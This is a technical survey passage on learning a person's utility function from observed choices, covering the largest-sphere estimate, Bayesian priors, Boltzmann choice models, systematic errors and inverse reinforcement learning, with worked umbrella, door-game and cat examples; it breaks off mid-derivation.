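From the game with two doors, the observer learned only that prize 2 is worth between 1/3 and 1 to the player, if prize 1 is worth 0 and prize 3 is worth 1. Suppose the player must now choose between prize 2 for certain and a lottery that gives prize 3 with a 60% chance and prize 1 otherwise. The lottery has an expected utility of 0.6, so the player will take prize 2 if it is worth more than that and the lottery if it is worth less. The feasible region contains values above and below 0.6, so to make a prediction the observer has to pick one utility function from the region or weight them all.

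### The centre of the largest sphere

FLUF picks one by geometry. Hansen and colleagues fit the largest possible sphere into the region and take its centre as the estimate. Call the centre p and the radius r, and write constraint k as c_k1·v₁ + … + c_km·vₘ > 0. The distance from p to the plane of this constraint is the left-hand side, evaluated at p, divided by √(c_k1² + … + c_km²). The sphere fits if no plane is closer to p than r, which gives the following problem:

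maximise r, subject to

c_k1·p₁ + … + c_km·pₘ ≥ r · √(c_k1² + … + c_km²) for every constraint k,

r ≤ pᵢ ≤ 1 − r for every utility entry i.

The last line keeps the sphere inside the region where all utilities lie between 0 and 1. The square roots are known constants, so this is a linear programme that standard software can solve. If the largest r is positive, the centre satisfies every strict inequality, and if it is 0, no utility function does.

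Hansen and colleagues chose the centre of the region because FLUF's constraints are too loose and admit some utility functions that don't explain the data. They expected most of these to lie near the edges, so a utility function far from every edge should be more likely to explain the data.

The door game does not support this. FLUF's only useful constraint there is −0.3v₁ + 0.2v₂ + 0.1v₃ > 0, which comes from the button. The largest sphere has a radius of 0.308, and its centre gives the three prizes utilities of 0.308, 0.692 and 0.692. At these values a red light and a green light are worth the same to the player, so the two doors tie and the utilities do not explain the choice of door B. The centre is the point farthest from FLUF's constraints, but it lies exactly on the edge of the true region. Its utilities also imply that the player would prefer prize 2 to any lottery with a chance of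 prize 1, however small.

This is a single observation, and tighter constraints give a better result. The same programme works on the exact region for the game, where the centre gives prizes 1, 2 and 3 utilities of 0.167, 0.597 and 0.833. On a scale where prize 1 is worth 0 and prize 3 is worth 1, prize 2 is worth 0.646, so the player should prefer it to the 60% lottery.

But if the observer sets the utilities of prizes 1 and 3 to 0 and 1 before looking for the centre, only v₂ is unknown. The "sphere" is then an interval from 1/3 to 1, with midpoint 0.667. The two calculations use the same evidence but give different answers about a lottery with a 65% chance of prize 3. They differ because the centre of the sphere depends on the distances between utility functions, and those distances depend on how we write the functions down.

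The centre may also not be unique. If no observation bears on some entry of a utility table, its coefficient is 0 in every constraint, and any value for it between r and 1 − r solves the programme equally well. The value returned then depends on the software used.

### Weighting by a prior

The alternative is to start with a prior, a probability distribution over utility functions that describes what the observer believed before seeing any choices. If the agent always chooses optimally, its utility function must explain every choice it makes. Conditioning on the choices therefore removes all the probability outside the feasible region and scales up the rest to sum to 1. The relative weights inside the region don't change.

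Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, introduced this approach for decision trees, and Lei applies the same conditioning to influence diagrams. According to Hansen and colleagues, the 2001 method and FLUF reach the same region when both describe the utilities in the same way. The two methods differ in what they do inside that region, and FLUF, unlike the 2001 method, needs no prior.

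With many unknown utilities, nobody can calculate the conditioned distribution directly, so Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit sample from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of utility functions. In its simplest form, the walk starts at a point inside the region and proposes a small random step. It rejects any step that would leave the region, accepts any step to a point with higher prior density, and accepts a step to a point with half the density half the time. After many steps, the walk has visited each part of the region roughly in proportion to its probability. The observer then solves the diagram for each sampled utility function and counts how often each option comes out best, which gives a probability for every possible future choice.

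Such walks work well in regions without gaps. Ha et al. (2001) propose using algorithms that sample a convex region almost uniformly in polynomial time to compare people whose utility functions are only partly known. But the exact region can consist of separate pieces, and a walk with small steps may never cross from one to another. The observer can avoid this problem with a slower method: draw utility functions from the prior, solve the diagram for each, and keep those that reproduce every observed choice. In the door game with a uniform prior, this method would reject eight draws in nine. With hundreds of observed choices, it would reject almost every draw.

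The game has only one informative unknown, so we can do the conditioning by hand. If the prior for v₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, then after conditioning it is uniform between 1/3 and 1, with a mean of 0.667. If the prior density is instead proportional to 1 − v₂, because the observer thinks people usually care most about the top prize, the mean after conditioning is 0.556.

| Prior density | Mean of v₂ | Probability that the player prefers prize 2 to the 60% lottery |
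|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.667 | 60% |
| Proportional to 1 − v₂ | 0.556 | 36% |

The two observers have seen the same game and agree about the feasible region, yet they make opposite predictions.

The table has two columns of results because a learned utility function has two uses. An adviser who chooses on the player's behalf needs only the mean utilities. Expected utility is linear in the utilities, so averaging it over the uncertain utilities gives the same result as computing it from their means. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses this to find the best strategy under uncertain utilities by solving the influence diagram once, with the means in its utility tables.

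Predicting the player's choice requires the whole distribution of v₂. With the second prior and a lottery that has a 54% chance of prize 3, the adviser should recommend prize 2, since 0.556 is more than 0.54. But v₂ has only a 48% chance of exceeding 0.54, so the player is slightly more likely to take the lottery.

### How much the prior decides

The choice of prior can still matter here after a lot of data, so the usual Bayesian defence, that enough data will overwhelm any reasonable prior, is weaker. In the umbrella problem, once the observer has narrowed w, the disutility of getting wet, to between 2.87 and 11.89, ten more years of the same forecasts would change neither the interval nor the weights inside it.

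There is also no neutral prior over the values of w that fit. Suppose a new forecast gives a 17% chance of rain, so that the person should take the umbrella if w is above 5.88. A uniform prior over the interval for w gives this a probability of 67%. But it is equally natural to describe the person by the chance of rain at which they start to carry an umbrella, which is 1/w and lies between 0.084 and 0.349. A uniform prior over this threshold gives a 32% probability that the person should take the umbrella.

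Using the centre of the sphere has the same difficulty. With one unknown, the centre is the midpoint of the interval. The midpoint for w is 7.38, which implies taking the umbrella at a 17% chance of rain, but the midpoint for the threshold is 0.216, which implies leaving it. FLUF has no explicit prior, but its choice of coordinates has a similar effect.

The objection is only partly right, because some predictions hold throughout the region and so are the same for every prior that doesn't exclude part of it in advance. This person takes the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 35% and leaves it if the chance is below 8%. In the door game, the player prefers prize 2 to any lottery with less than a 1/3 chance of prize 3. The prior matters between these limits, and only new kinds of choices can bring the limits closer together.

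A prior can also include real information, such as the belief that similar options have similar utilities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities (2025)* expresses this belief with a Gaussian process, which treats utility as an unknown curve. In the paper's example, each act corresponds to a number between 1 and 9. A choice between two acts is then also evidence about the acts near them, and the model can give probabilities for choices from sets of options that the person has never faced. This would suit a utility node that depends on an amount of money, for instance, but would help little with three unrelated prizes.

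### Learning the prior from other people

The best answer to the objection is to take the prior from data about similar people. Chajewska and Koller (2013) show how to do this in *Utilities as Random Variables*, first presented in 2000, using a database of utilities that interviewers elicited from many people. They treat a person's utility for an outcome like any other uncertain quantity and estimate its distribution in the population.

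The model assumes that the population consists of several types of people. Within each type, the numbers in a person's utility function follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions that can also represent correlations. It treats the recorded utilities as the true ones plus random noise, because people answer questions about their utilities imprecisely. Each person's type is unknown and some utilities are missing, so the algorithm alternates between estimating each person's probable type and missing utilities from the current distributions, and re-estimating the distributions from the completed data.

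Chajewska and Koller also search for additive structure, in which the utility is a sum of smaller functions, like the utility nodes of an influence diagram. Four attributes A, B, C and D with three values each have 81 combinations. If the utility is a sum of one function of A, one of B and C, and one of C and D, then 17 numbers determine it. The search starts from some structure and repeatedly adds an attribute to a function, deletes one, or introduces a new function, keeping changes that raise the estimated probability of the data. Each type of person can have a different structure.

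The data came from a study of prenatal diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco. The women had to decide whether to have a test for Down's syndrome, and which one. Both available tests carry a risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate one carries the higher risk. There are 108 possible outcomes, each a combination of the test, the condition of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knew, and whether she can have another pregnancy. Interviewers could cover only about ten outcomes an hour. Of 70 women, 51 completed the interview, in which they valued 22 outcomes both on a visual scale and by the standard gamble, which uses lotteries as in the example of Cardiff and Bangkok.

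Chajewska and Koller tried models with one, two and three types, and three types worked best for both methods. Models with several types scored substantially higher than models with one, and letting each type have its own structure raised the score further. Among other dependencies, they found that the value women placed on avoiding the loss of a pregnancy was related to the condition of the fetus and the prospect of another pregnancy.

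They warn that the database is too small to treat the models as the true structure of the population's utilities, and their tests on artificial data support this. In a simpler problem with 12 outcomes and two types of people, the algorithm always found the same pair of structures from samples of 10 to 100, whatever the real ones were. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 samples to find the right structures or come within one variable of them. Their database has only 51 women, divided among three types. The search also allowed no more than three types, so the result doesn't show that there are three rather than four.

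A prior can be useful even if its structure is wrong. Chajewska, Koller and Parr tested a simpler prior, a single Gaussian with no correlations, on the same 51 women because the database was too small for anything more complex. They learned the prior from four fifths of the women and used it to advise the rest. Their program asks for choices between a certain outcome and a lottery. Each answer puts a utility above or below a known number, so it acts as a constraint just as an observed choice does. The program then conditions the prior on the answer and asks the question that should most improve its recommendation. It stops when the expected loss from a wrong recommendation falls below a chosen limit.

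With the looser of two limits, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the age assumed for the mother, and the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 (worst outcome) to 1 (best). With the stricter limit, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. Both are very few questions for a problem with 108 outcomes. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem (2013)*, which dates from 1998, also needed only a few easy questions, because it assigned each new person to one of a small number of typical utility functions.

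Some recommendations were much worse than average. Under the looser limit, the largest loss to any woman was 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the worst outcome and the best. The stricter limit reduced the largest loss to 0.087. A population prior works best for people who resemble the population, and a few answers may not be enough to identify someone who doesn't. The program also chose its questions for their information value. Someone who only observes behaviour can't do this, so a few observed choices will usually be less informative than a few answers.

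Even with population data, some choices remain arbitrary. The standard gamble and the visual scale give very different utilities for the same person, so Chajewska and Koller had to treat the results as two separate databases. The standard gamble seems the better source for predicting choices under risk, since its questions are themselves choices under risk. The observer must also decide whose utilities to use. Chajewska and Koller mention evidence that people who have lived through an outcome tend to value it more highly than people who only imagine it, so a prior learned from one group could mislead about the other.

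## Learning from inconsistent choices

Suppose the person in the umbrella problem takes the umbrella after a sunny forecast and leaves it at home after a cloudy one. The first choice implies that w, the disutility of getting wet, is above 11.89, and the second implies that it is below 2.87. No value of w satisfies both conditions, so the feasible region is empty and will remain empty whatever is observed later.

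To repair the region, the observer has to decide which choice was a mistake, and the inferred preferences depend heavily on that decision. Suppose the person also took the umbrella after a rainy forecast, which requires w to be above 1.39. If the sunny-day choice was the mistake, w lies between 1.39 and 2.87. If the cloudy-day choice was the mistake, w is above 11.89. If the rainy-day choice was the mistake, the other two choices fit only someone who enjoys getting wet and, to a lesser degree, enjoys carrying an umbrella.

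Conflicts like this are common. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite an earlier finding that people who face the same risky choice again choose the same way about 75 to 85% of the time on average. At 80%, someone who faces ten different choices twice each has only an 11% chance of making all ten the same way both times. Chen and Liu suggest that the person's utilities may change with circumstances, or that the person may make errors because of mood, limited attention or a misreading of the options.

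### Random deviations from a true utility function

Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, assume that a person has a true utility function but sometimes deviates from it at random. They drop the assumption that some utility function explains everything the person does, because it rarely holds in real decision problems. Each choice is still evidence about the person's utilities, but a single deviation no longer rules out the true utility function.

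Nielsen and Jensen proposed two algorithms, one that learns from a batch of recorded choices and another that adapts as choices come in, which suits people whose preferences change over time. According to Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), these were the first computationally tractable algorithms for learning utilities from potentially inconsistent behaviour. In Nielsen and Jensen's experiments, both converged towards the true utility function even with very few observations. Checking this requires knowing the true function, so the experiments don't show whether real people's errors are random in the way the algorithms assume.

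### When the utilities change

Hansen and colleagues keep the strict inequalities, and when no utility function satisfies them all, they discard observations. The choice of which to discard depends on the suspected cause of the conflict. If the agent's utilities drift gradually or jump to new values, the oldest choices are the least reliable, so the method deletes observations from the oldest onwards until the rest are consistent. If the utilities stay fixed but a faulty sensor corrupts some of the records, a new record that contradicts many old ones is probably the wrong one. In this case, the method discards the oldest records for the first few conflicts, in case an early error went unnoticed, and the newest after that.

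The observer sees the same empty region whether a record is corrupt or the utilities have changed. Hansen and colleagues suggest that an observer who knows how often records are corrupt could treat conflicting new records as corrupt until conflicts exceed that rate, and then conclude that the utilities have changed. They did not test this, and their experiments never combine corrupt records with changing utilities.

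Another method tried in the paper weakens constraints as they age. With each new observation, it moves every negative coefficient in the old constraints towards 0, for example by a tenth of its original value. At that rate, a constraint excludes nothing after ten more observations.

The same report introduces two alternatives to FLUF, which loosens its constraints to allow for unobserved choices. The new methods instead impute those choices, filling them in with guesses, and then proceed as if every choice had been observed.

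The first method, Utility Iteration, predicts choices from its current estimate of the utilities, and in the game with two doors it has to predict which button the player would press on green. The centre found from the button pressed on red was 0.308, 0.692 and 0.692 for the three prizes. At these values, pressing C on green has an expected utility of 0.654, against 0.577 for the other button, so the method assumes that the player would press C. The choice of door then implies that prize 3 is worth more than prize 2. Two ninths of all utility functions between 0 and 1 satisfy both constraints, compared with half under FLUF and one ninth under the exact method.

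The centre of this smaller region gives prize 2 a utility of 0.35, on the scale where prize 1 is worth 0 and prize 3 is worth 1. This value explains both observed choices, which FLUF's centre did not. But a player with these utilities would press D on green, which contradicts the guess used to reach this estimate.

The other method, Imputing by Comparison, compares the likely outcomes of each option with the outcomes of choices the agent has actually made, and fills in the option whose likely outcomes match most closely. With either method, wrong guesses can leave the region empty even if the agent is consistent, and the method then deletes a genuine observation.

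Hansen and colleagues compared the three methods on their two-decision diagram, using ten runs of 200 observations for each kind of behaviour. In the drift experiments, each utility moved by up to 0.01 after every observation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The utilities moved steadily in one direction, wandered at random, or wandered within 20% of their starting values. In another experiment, the utilities jumped once, after 100 observations, enough to change the agent's choice in at least a third of the contexts. The table shows the approximate share of choices that each method predicted correctly.

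| Agent's utilities | Earlier decision, FLUF | Earlier decision, imputation methods | Last decision, all methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 80% | 97–100% | 98% |
| Drifting one way or at random | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Drifting within 20% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Shortly before a jump | 80% | 99% | 95% |
| 30 observations after the jump | 99% | 99% | 98% |

Imputation mostly helps with the earlier decision. FLUF's 99% after the jump is misleading, because under the new utilities the agent's best choice in the earlier decision was the same in every context. Immediately after the jump, all three methods were still applying the old utilities and predicted only about 20% of the last decisions correctly, which is worse than guessing at random among the three options.

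Drift worsened predictions most for the last decision, which had been easy to predict, probably because the methods deleted so many observations. They kept about ten on average under drift, compared with about 75 when the utilities were fixed. Even so, when utilities drifted in one direction, the predicted policies eventually achieved between 92 and 96% of the best possible expected utility.

Letting constraints weaken with age made recovery from the jump much faster. All three methods returned to 96% of the best expected utility within five observations, whereas FLUF with deletion took 30 to return to 98%. However, weakening the constraints lowered expected utility by about two percentage points before the jump, when the old observations were still accurate.

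To test how the methods handle corrupt records, Hansen and colleagues gave each observation a 5% chance of having three of its variables reset at random. With the rule for corrupt records, both imputation methods reached 99% of the best expected utility after about 40 observations. Utility Iteration without that rule mostly stayed between 97 and 99%, so the rule helped only a little. The test was also mild, because only about 5% of observations were corrupted and a reset variable does not always change the recorded choice. By comparison, people whose choices are 75 to 85% consistent err 8 to 15% of the time, assuming two options and a constant error rate.

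Imputation is slow, but it works on larger problems than FLUF. In the four-decision diagram that was too large for FLUF, Utility Iteration processed 200 observations in about 16 hours. When utilities drifted within 20%, its policies achieved 83% to 91% of the best expected utility.

Hansen and colleagues add that changing behaviour may mean only that the diagram is incomplete. A footballer who used to play defensively to save strength may become more aggressive as he gets fitter. If the diagram included his fitness, a fixed utility function could explain the change.

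### The Boltzmann choice rule

When a method deletes an observation, it treats the choice as worthless, and when it keeps one, it treats the choice as infallible. The Boltzmann choice rule avoids both extremes by making better options more probable:

P(a) = exp(β · EU(a)) / Σ_b exp(β · EU(b)),

where the sum covers all the available options. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows the agent comes ever closer to always choosing the best option.

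With two options, only the difference Δ between their expected utilities matters, and the agent chooses the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)). If Δ is 0.2, this probability is 0.55 at β = 1 and 0.88 at β = 10. The agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones. At β = 10, it chooses the worse option 12% of the time when Δ is 0.2, but less than 1% of the time when Δ is 0.5.

Economists call the two-option version of the Boltzmann rule the binary logit model. In Chen and Liu's explanation, the person adds a random error to the expected utility of each option and picks the option with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is similar to a normal distribution but has slightly heavier tails, the choice probabilities are exactly those given by the Boltzmann rule.

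Under the Boltzmann rule, inconsistent choices can reveal more than consistent ones. Suppose someone takes the umbrella nine times out of ten after a cloudy forecast and twice out of ten after a sunny one. No value of w satisfies the strict inequalities for all of these choices. Under the Boltzmann rule, the cloudy days give β(0.349w − 1) = ln 9 and the sunny days give β(0.084w − 1) = −ln 4, so β ≈ 2.5 and w ≈ 5.4. If the person had the same preferences but always chose consistently, the observer could only have inferred that w is between 2.87 and 11.89.

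The extra precision comes from assuming that errors become rarer as the stakes rise, at exactly the rate the formula gives. Someone who picks the wrong option about 15% of the time, regardless of the stakes, could easily produce the same record. Under that model, w could again be anywhere between 2.87 and 11.89.

The rule also makes the calculations harder, because the unknown utilities now appear inside exponentials and linear programming no longer applies. For choices between pairs of lotteries, Chen and Liu show that the utility function and error size that make the observed choices most probable can still be found by solving a convex problem, a kind that computers handle well. They also require the utility function to be increasing and concave. Sequences of decisions are more difficult, because the value of an early choice depends on how often the person will err later, which depends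 on the unknown utilities. Maximum causal entropy methods in inverse reinforcement learning use a version of the rule for such sequences.

People seem to interpret one another's choices in a similar way. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) combines the logit rule with Bayes' rule to predict what an observer would conclude from a choice. Someone who takes a single sweet of type X and gives up four others probably likes X a lot, whereas someone who takes X along with three other sweets and gives up only one may just want more sweets. Participants ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for X, and the model's predictions agreed with their rankings.

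In a second experiment, the model also predicted a result that earlier psychological theories could not explain. In a third experiment, participants did not expect other people to maximise utility perfectly. These experiments tested how people interpret choices, so they aren't evidence that people choose according to the rule.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The most serious objection to these methods is that many human errors are systematic. For example, someone whose w is 5 may mean to take the umbrella after every rainy forecast but forget it six times out of ten. An observer who applies the Boltzmann rule sees the person leave the umbrella at home more often than not, and infers that leaving it is the better option, so w must be below 1.39. More observations would make the observer more confident in this wrong estimate.

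*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

They include the errors in the model of the agent. Their agents follow the Boltzmann rule but may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically, which means that an outcome after a delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. If k = 1 and the delay is measured in days, an agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But the same agent prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts for $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts for $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the agent switches and takes the $100.

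Only some people foresee such reversals. In the paper's main example, Alice and Beth each walk through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Alice, who is naive about her future choices, takes the shortest route to the café and is tempted into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth has similar preferences but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A good planner with full knowledge would not have walked as Alice did. If she preferred the café, she would have kept going, and if she preferred doughnuts, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer.

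The model starts with uniform priors over the agent's utilities, beliefs, discount rate, rationality parameter and degree of foresight, and infers all of them together. In one test, the agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, whereas a model that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café. A split of 27 to 23 is too close to even to establish a majority view, but it shows that many people don't assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

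In the other experiments, subjects explained a single walk. When 120 subjects had evidence that the walker liked the café and knew the town, they rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 subjects, who didn't have this evidence, more often mentioned a false belief or a preference for one of the places, and the model also favoured these explanations. For instance, Beth might have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. A model that allows for more kinds of error can explain the same walk in more ways, so it needs more data to distinguish between the explanations.

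Evans and colleagues judge their model by whether its inferences agree with people's, since nobody can check what the fictional Alice prefers. They list finding a better standard as a priority for future work.

Muehlhauser and Helm look to the brain for the source of the errors. They describe a "model-free" system, which repeats actions that worked before, and a "model-based" system, which pursues goals by representing the outcomes of actions. The two can value the same option differently. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore suggest replacing Nielsen and Jensen's random deviations with deviations caused by valuation systems other than the model-based one, and using neuroscience to predict when they occur. A smoker's habit would then count as interference, and the utility function would come from the model-based system alone.

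This is a research proposal, with no algorithm or test. It depends on the model-based system being more consistent than behaviour as a whole, which they present only as a possibility. They also report that the firing rates of the neurons that encode expected utility are random, so some randomness would remain. They trust the model-based system on the grounds that people would endorse its judgements on reflection, which is a claim about which values should count.

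### Telling errors from preferences

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that some claim of this kind is unavoidable. It divides an agent into a reward function R, which describes what the agent values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. The observer knows the agent's complete policy and tries to find the right pair of p and R.

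Their first premise is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. For every reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and produces the observed behaviour. Without an assumption about the planner, the behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function. Whatever a helper then does for the agent, the loss under some compatible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

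An obvious response is to prefer simple explanations, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Their second premise is that some absurd pairs are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be. Every compatible pair produces the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy, and a few lines of code can turn the policy into a pair. One such pair has a reward of 0 for everything and a planner that follows the policy. Another has a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and a planner that maximises immediate reward, which makes everything the person does perfectly rational, including forgetting the umbrella.

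The third premise concerns a rational agent with reward R and an anti-rational agent that has reward −R and always chooses the worst option. The two behave identically. Suppose someone gains 1 from carrying an umbrella and 5 from getting wet, but always picks the option with the lower expected utility. After a cloudy forecast, taking the umbrella is worth 1 to this person and leaving it is worth 1.74, so they take it. After a sunny forecast, leaving it is worth only 0.42, so they leave it. An ordinary person who loses 1 by carrying the umbrella and 5 by getting wet would make the same choices. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the length of a program, so simplicity hardly helps to distinguish between the two.

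These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description, but Armstrong and Mindermann would not count that language as reasonable.

The last premise is that the pair people would recognise as sensible is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. The sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias, for example how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and even within one person over time, so the pair must include details that the policy doesn't determine. And nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring values from behaviour,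 although people have been trying for a very long time.

This premise is the weakest. The sensible pair may be very complex, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest way to describe what people do may be to describe what they want and how they try to get it. The absurd pairs, which have to include the policy, would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. The same reasoning may also imply that simplicity is no guide to the real laws of nature, which few people believe, because a physicist could replace those laws with a single law under which the events of history simply happen.

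A defender could reply that the sensible pair contains information the policy lacks, since it classifies paying more because of an irrelevant number as a bias and paying more for better chocolate as a preference. But this reply is inconclusive, because a pair that contains more information than the policy can still be the shortest way to produce it.

The problem of opposites remains even if the last premise is false. An instruction to find the minimum is about as short as an instruction to find the maximum, so the correct sign may not give the shorter program. Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational or which reward functions are likely. They point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share some assumptions they did not learn by observation.

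Evans and colleagues make such an assumption when they treat undiscounted utility as what a person really prefers. Users of the Boltzmann rule make one when they require β to be positive. Reversing the sign of β and of every utility leaves each product β · EU unchanged, so every choice keeps the same probability. Someone who only wants to predict behaviour therefore doesn't need to know which signs are correct, but an adviser who got them wrong would tell people to carry an umbrella on sunny days and leave it at home when rain is likely.

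## Comparison with inverse reinforcement learning

Much of the research on inconsistent choices belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from behaviour in a Markov decision process. In such a process, the agent keeps returning to the same situations, and the same reward function applies each time. An influence diagram usually describes a problem that the agent faces once, with a fixed list of decisions. This difference affects how much an observer can learn and which preferences the model can express.

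### Markov decision processes

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build a Markov decision process from a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r, a discount factor and the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. At each step the agent sees the current state and picks an action. If the reward depends only on the state, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

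r(s₀) + γ · r(s₁) + γ² · r(s₂) + …,

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the agent gains nothing by remembering how it got there. A policy needs just one choice for each state.

Suppose a cat spends each hour in the kitchen, the hall or the garden. The hall lies between the other two, and every hour the cat can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring place. It always goes from the kitchen to the hall and from the hall to the garden, where it stays. The observer knows that γ is 0.9 and wants to learn the rewards r_K, r_H and r_G for an hour in each place.

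A cat that stays in the garden forever collects r_G · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10r_G. Starting from the hall, it collects r_H + 0.9 × 10r_G = r_H + 9r_G. Starting from the kitchen, it collects r_K + 0.9r_H + 8.1r_G.

When the cat leaves the hall for the garden instead of staying another hour, 10r_G must be at least r_H + 9r_G, so

r_G ≥ r_H.

When it leaves the kitchen for the hall, r_H + 9r_G must be at least r_K + 0.9r_H + 8.1r_G, so

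0.1r_H + 0.9r_G ≥ r_K.

The cat's other alternatives impose no constraints beyond these two conditions. If the hall is worth 0 and the garden 1, the kitchen can be worth anything up to 0.9. The cat may like the kitchen much better than the hall and cross the hall only to reach the garden. An observer who took every move as a preference for the next room would wrongly conclude that the cat prefers the hall to the kitchen.

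### Ng and Russell's inequalities

The same calculation works for any finite Markov decision process. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, and let V list the value of starting in each state. Then V = r + γPV, which gives

V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if, in every state, the observed action leads to states at least as valuable on average as any other action would. Writing P_a for the transition matrix of an agent that always takes action a, this means that for every a,

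(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition this way. The condition comes from Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The condition compares the policy only with agents that deviate for one step and then return to it. This is enough because a policy is optimal if no single-step change can improve it.

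These constraints are of the same kind as those in an influence diagram, where the coefficient of each utility entry was the difference a choice makes to the probability that the entry applies. The coefficient of each state's reward is now the difference a choice makes to the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted. By going to the hall at once instead of waiting an hour, the cat loses 0.9 discounted visits to the kitchen and gains 0.09 to the hall and 0.81 to the garden. The coefficients again sum to 0, so a constant reward function, such as the reward of 0 everywhere in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, fits any policy.

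Repetition does remove one difficulty. In the game with two doors, the observer could not interpret the choice of door without knowing which button the player would press on green. If the cat had stayed in the kitchen, it would have faced a choice the observer has already seen it make. Once the observer has seen a choice in every state, they know what would follow each alternative. The exact region then has flat sides and stays in one piece, so FLUF's looser bounds are unnecessary.

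The difficulty returns if the agent avoids some states. If a cat starts in the garden and never enters the kitchen, we never observe what it would do there. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, list this as a drawback of Ng and Russell's method, which needs a good estimate of the whole policy.

Ng and Russell pick one reward function from the region with a linear programme that maximises the gap in value between the observed actions and the next best ones. For the cat, with rewards between 0 and 1, this gives the garden 1 and the kitchen and hall 0. FLUF's largest sphere gives the kitchen 0.29, the hall 0.31 and the garden 0.71, which is almost the same answer after rescaling. Both methods treat the kitchen as about as good as the hall, although a kitchen nearly as good as the garden would also be consistent with the evidence. Rothkopf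 and Dimitrakakis add that in some problems the linear programme has no gap to maximise, because every action has an equally good alternative.

### Bayesian and maximum entropy methods

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. Their method starts from a prior over reward functions, uses the Boltzmann choice rule for the probability of each observed action, and samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis extend this by also putting a prior on the rationality parameter β, so that the observer learns both how reliable the agent is and what it values. Because the observer knows the transition probabilities, they cancel out of the posterior except through their effect on the agent's plans, so the chance outcomes of the agent's actions are not evidence about its rewards.

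Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the approach on simulated agents in random decision processes and random mazes, with 100 runs of each. The policies they computed from the learned rewards scored higher on the agents' own rewards than the agents' policies did. An adviser can therefore improve on the person it learned from, provided the person's deviations are mistakes.

When an unreliable agent makes several decisions in a row, the observer must also model how the agent values its own future choices. Suppose a later decision offers options worth 1 and 0, and β = 1, so the agent takes the better option 73% of the time. Ramachandran and Amir's method assigns this decision a value of 1, which assumes the agent will make no more errors. An agent that foresaw its own errors would value it at 0.73.

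Maximum causal entropy gives a third answer. It developed from the approach in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which was designed for noisy records of how people drive and navigate. The observer describes behaviour by features, such as the number of hours in each room. The observer then considers only policies with the same expected discounted totals of these features as the agent's, and chooses the most random of these to avoid assuming anything beyond the data. Randomness is measured by entropy, which is 0 for a certain choice and log 2, or 0.69, for an even choice between two options.

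The solution is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, where the value Q(s, a) of each action takes the place of its expected utility. These values and the values V(s) of the states satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)).

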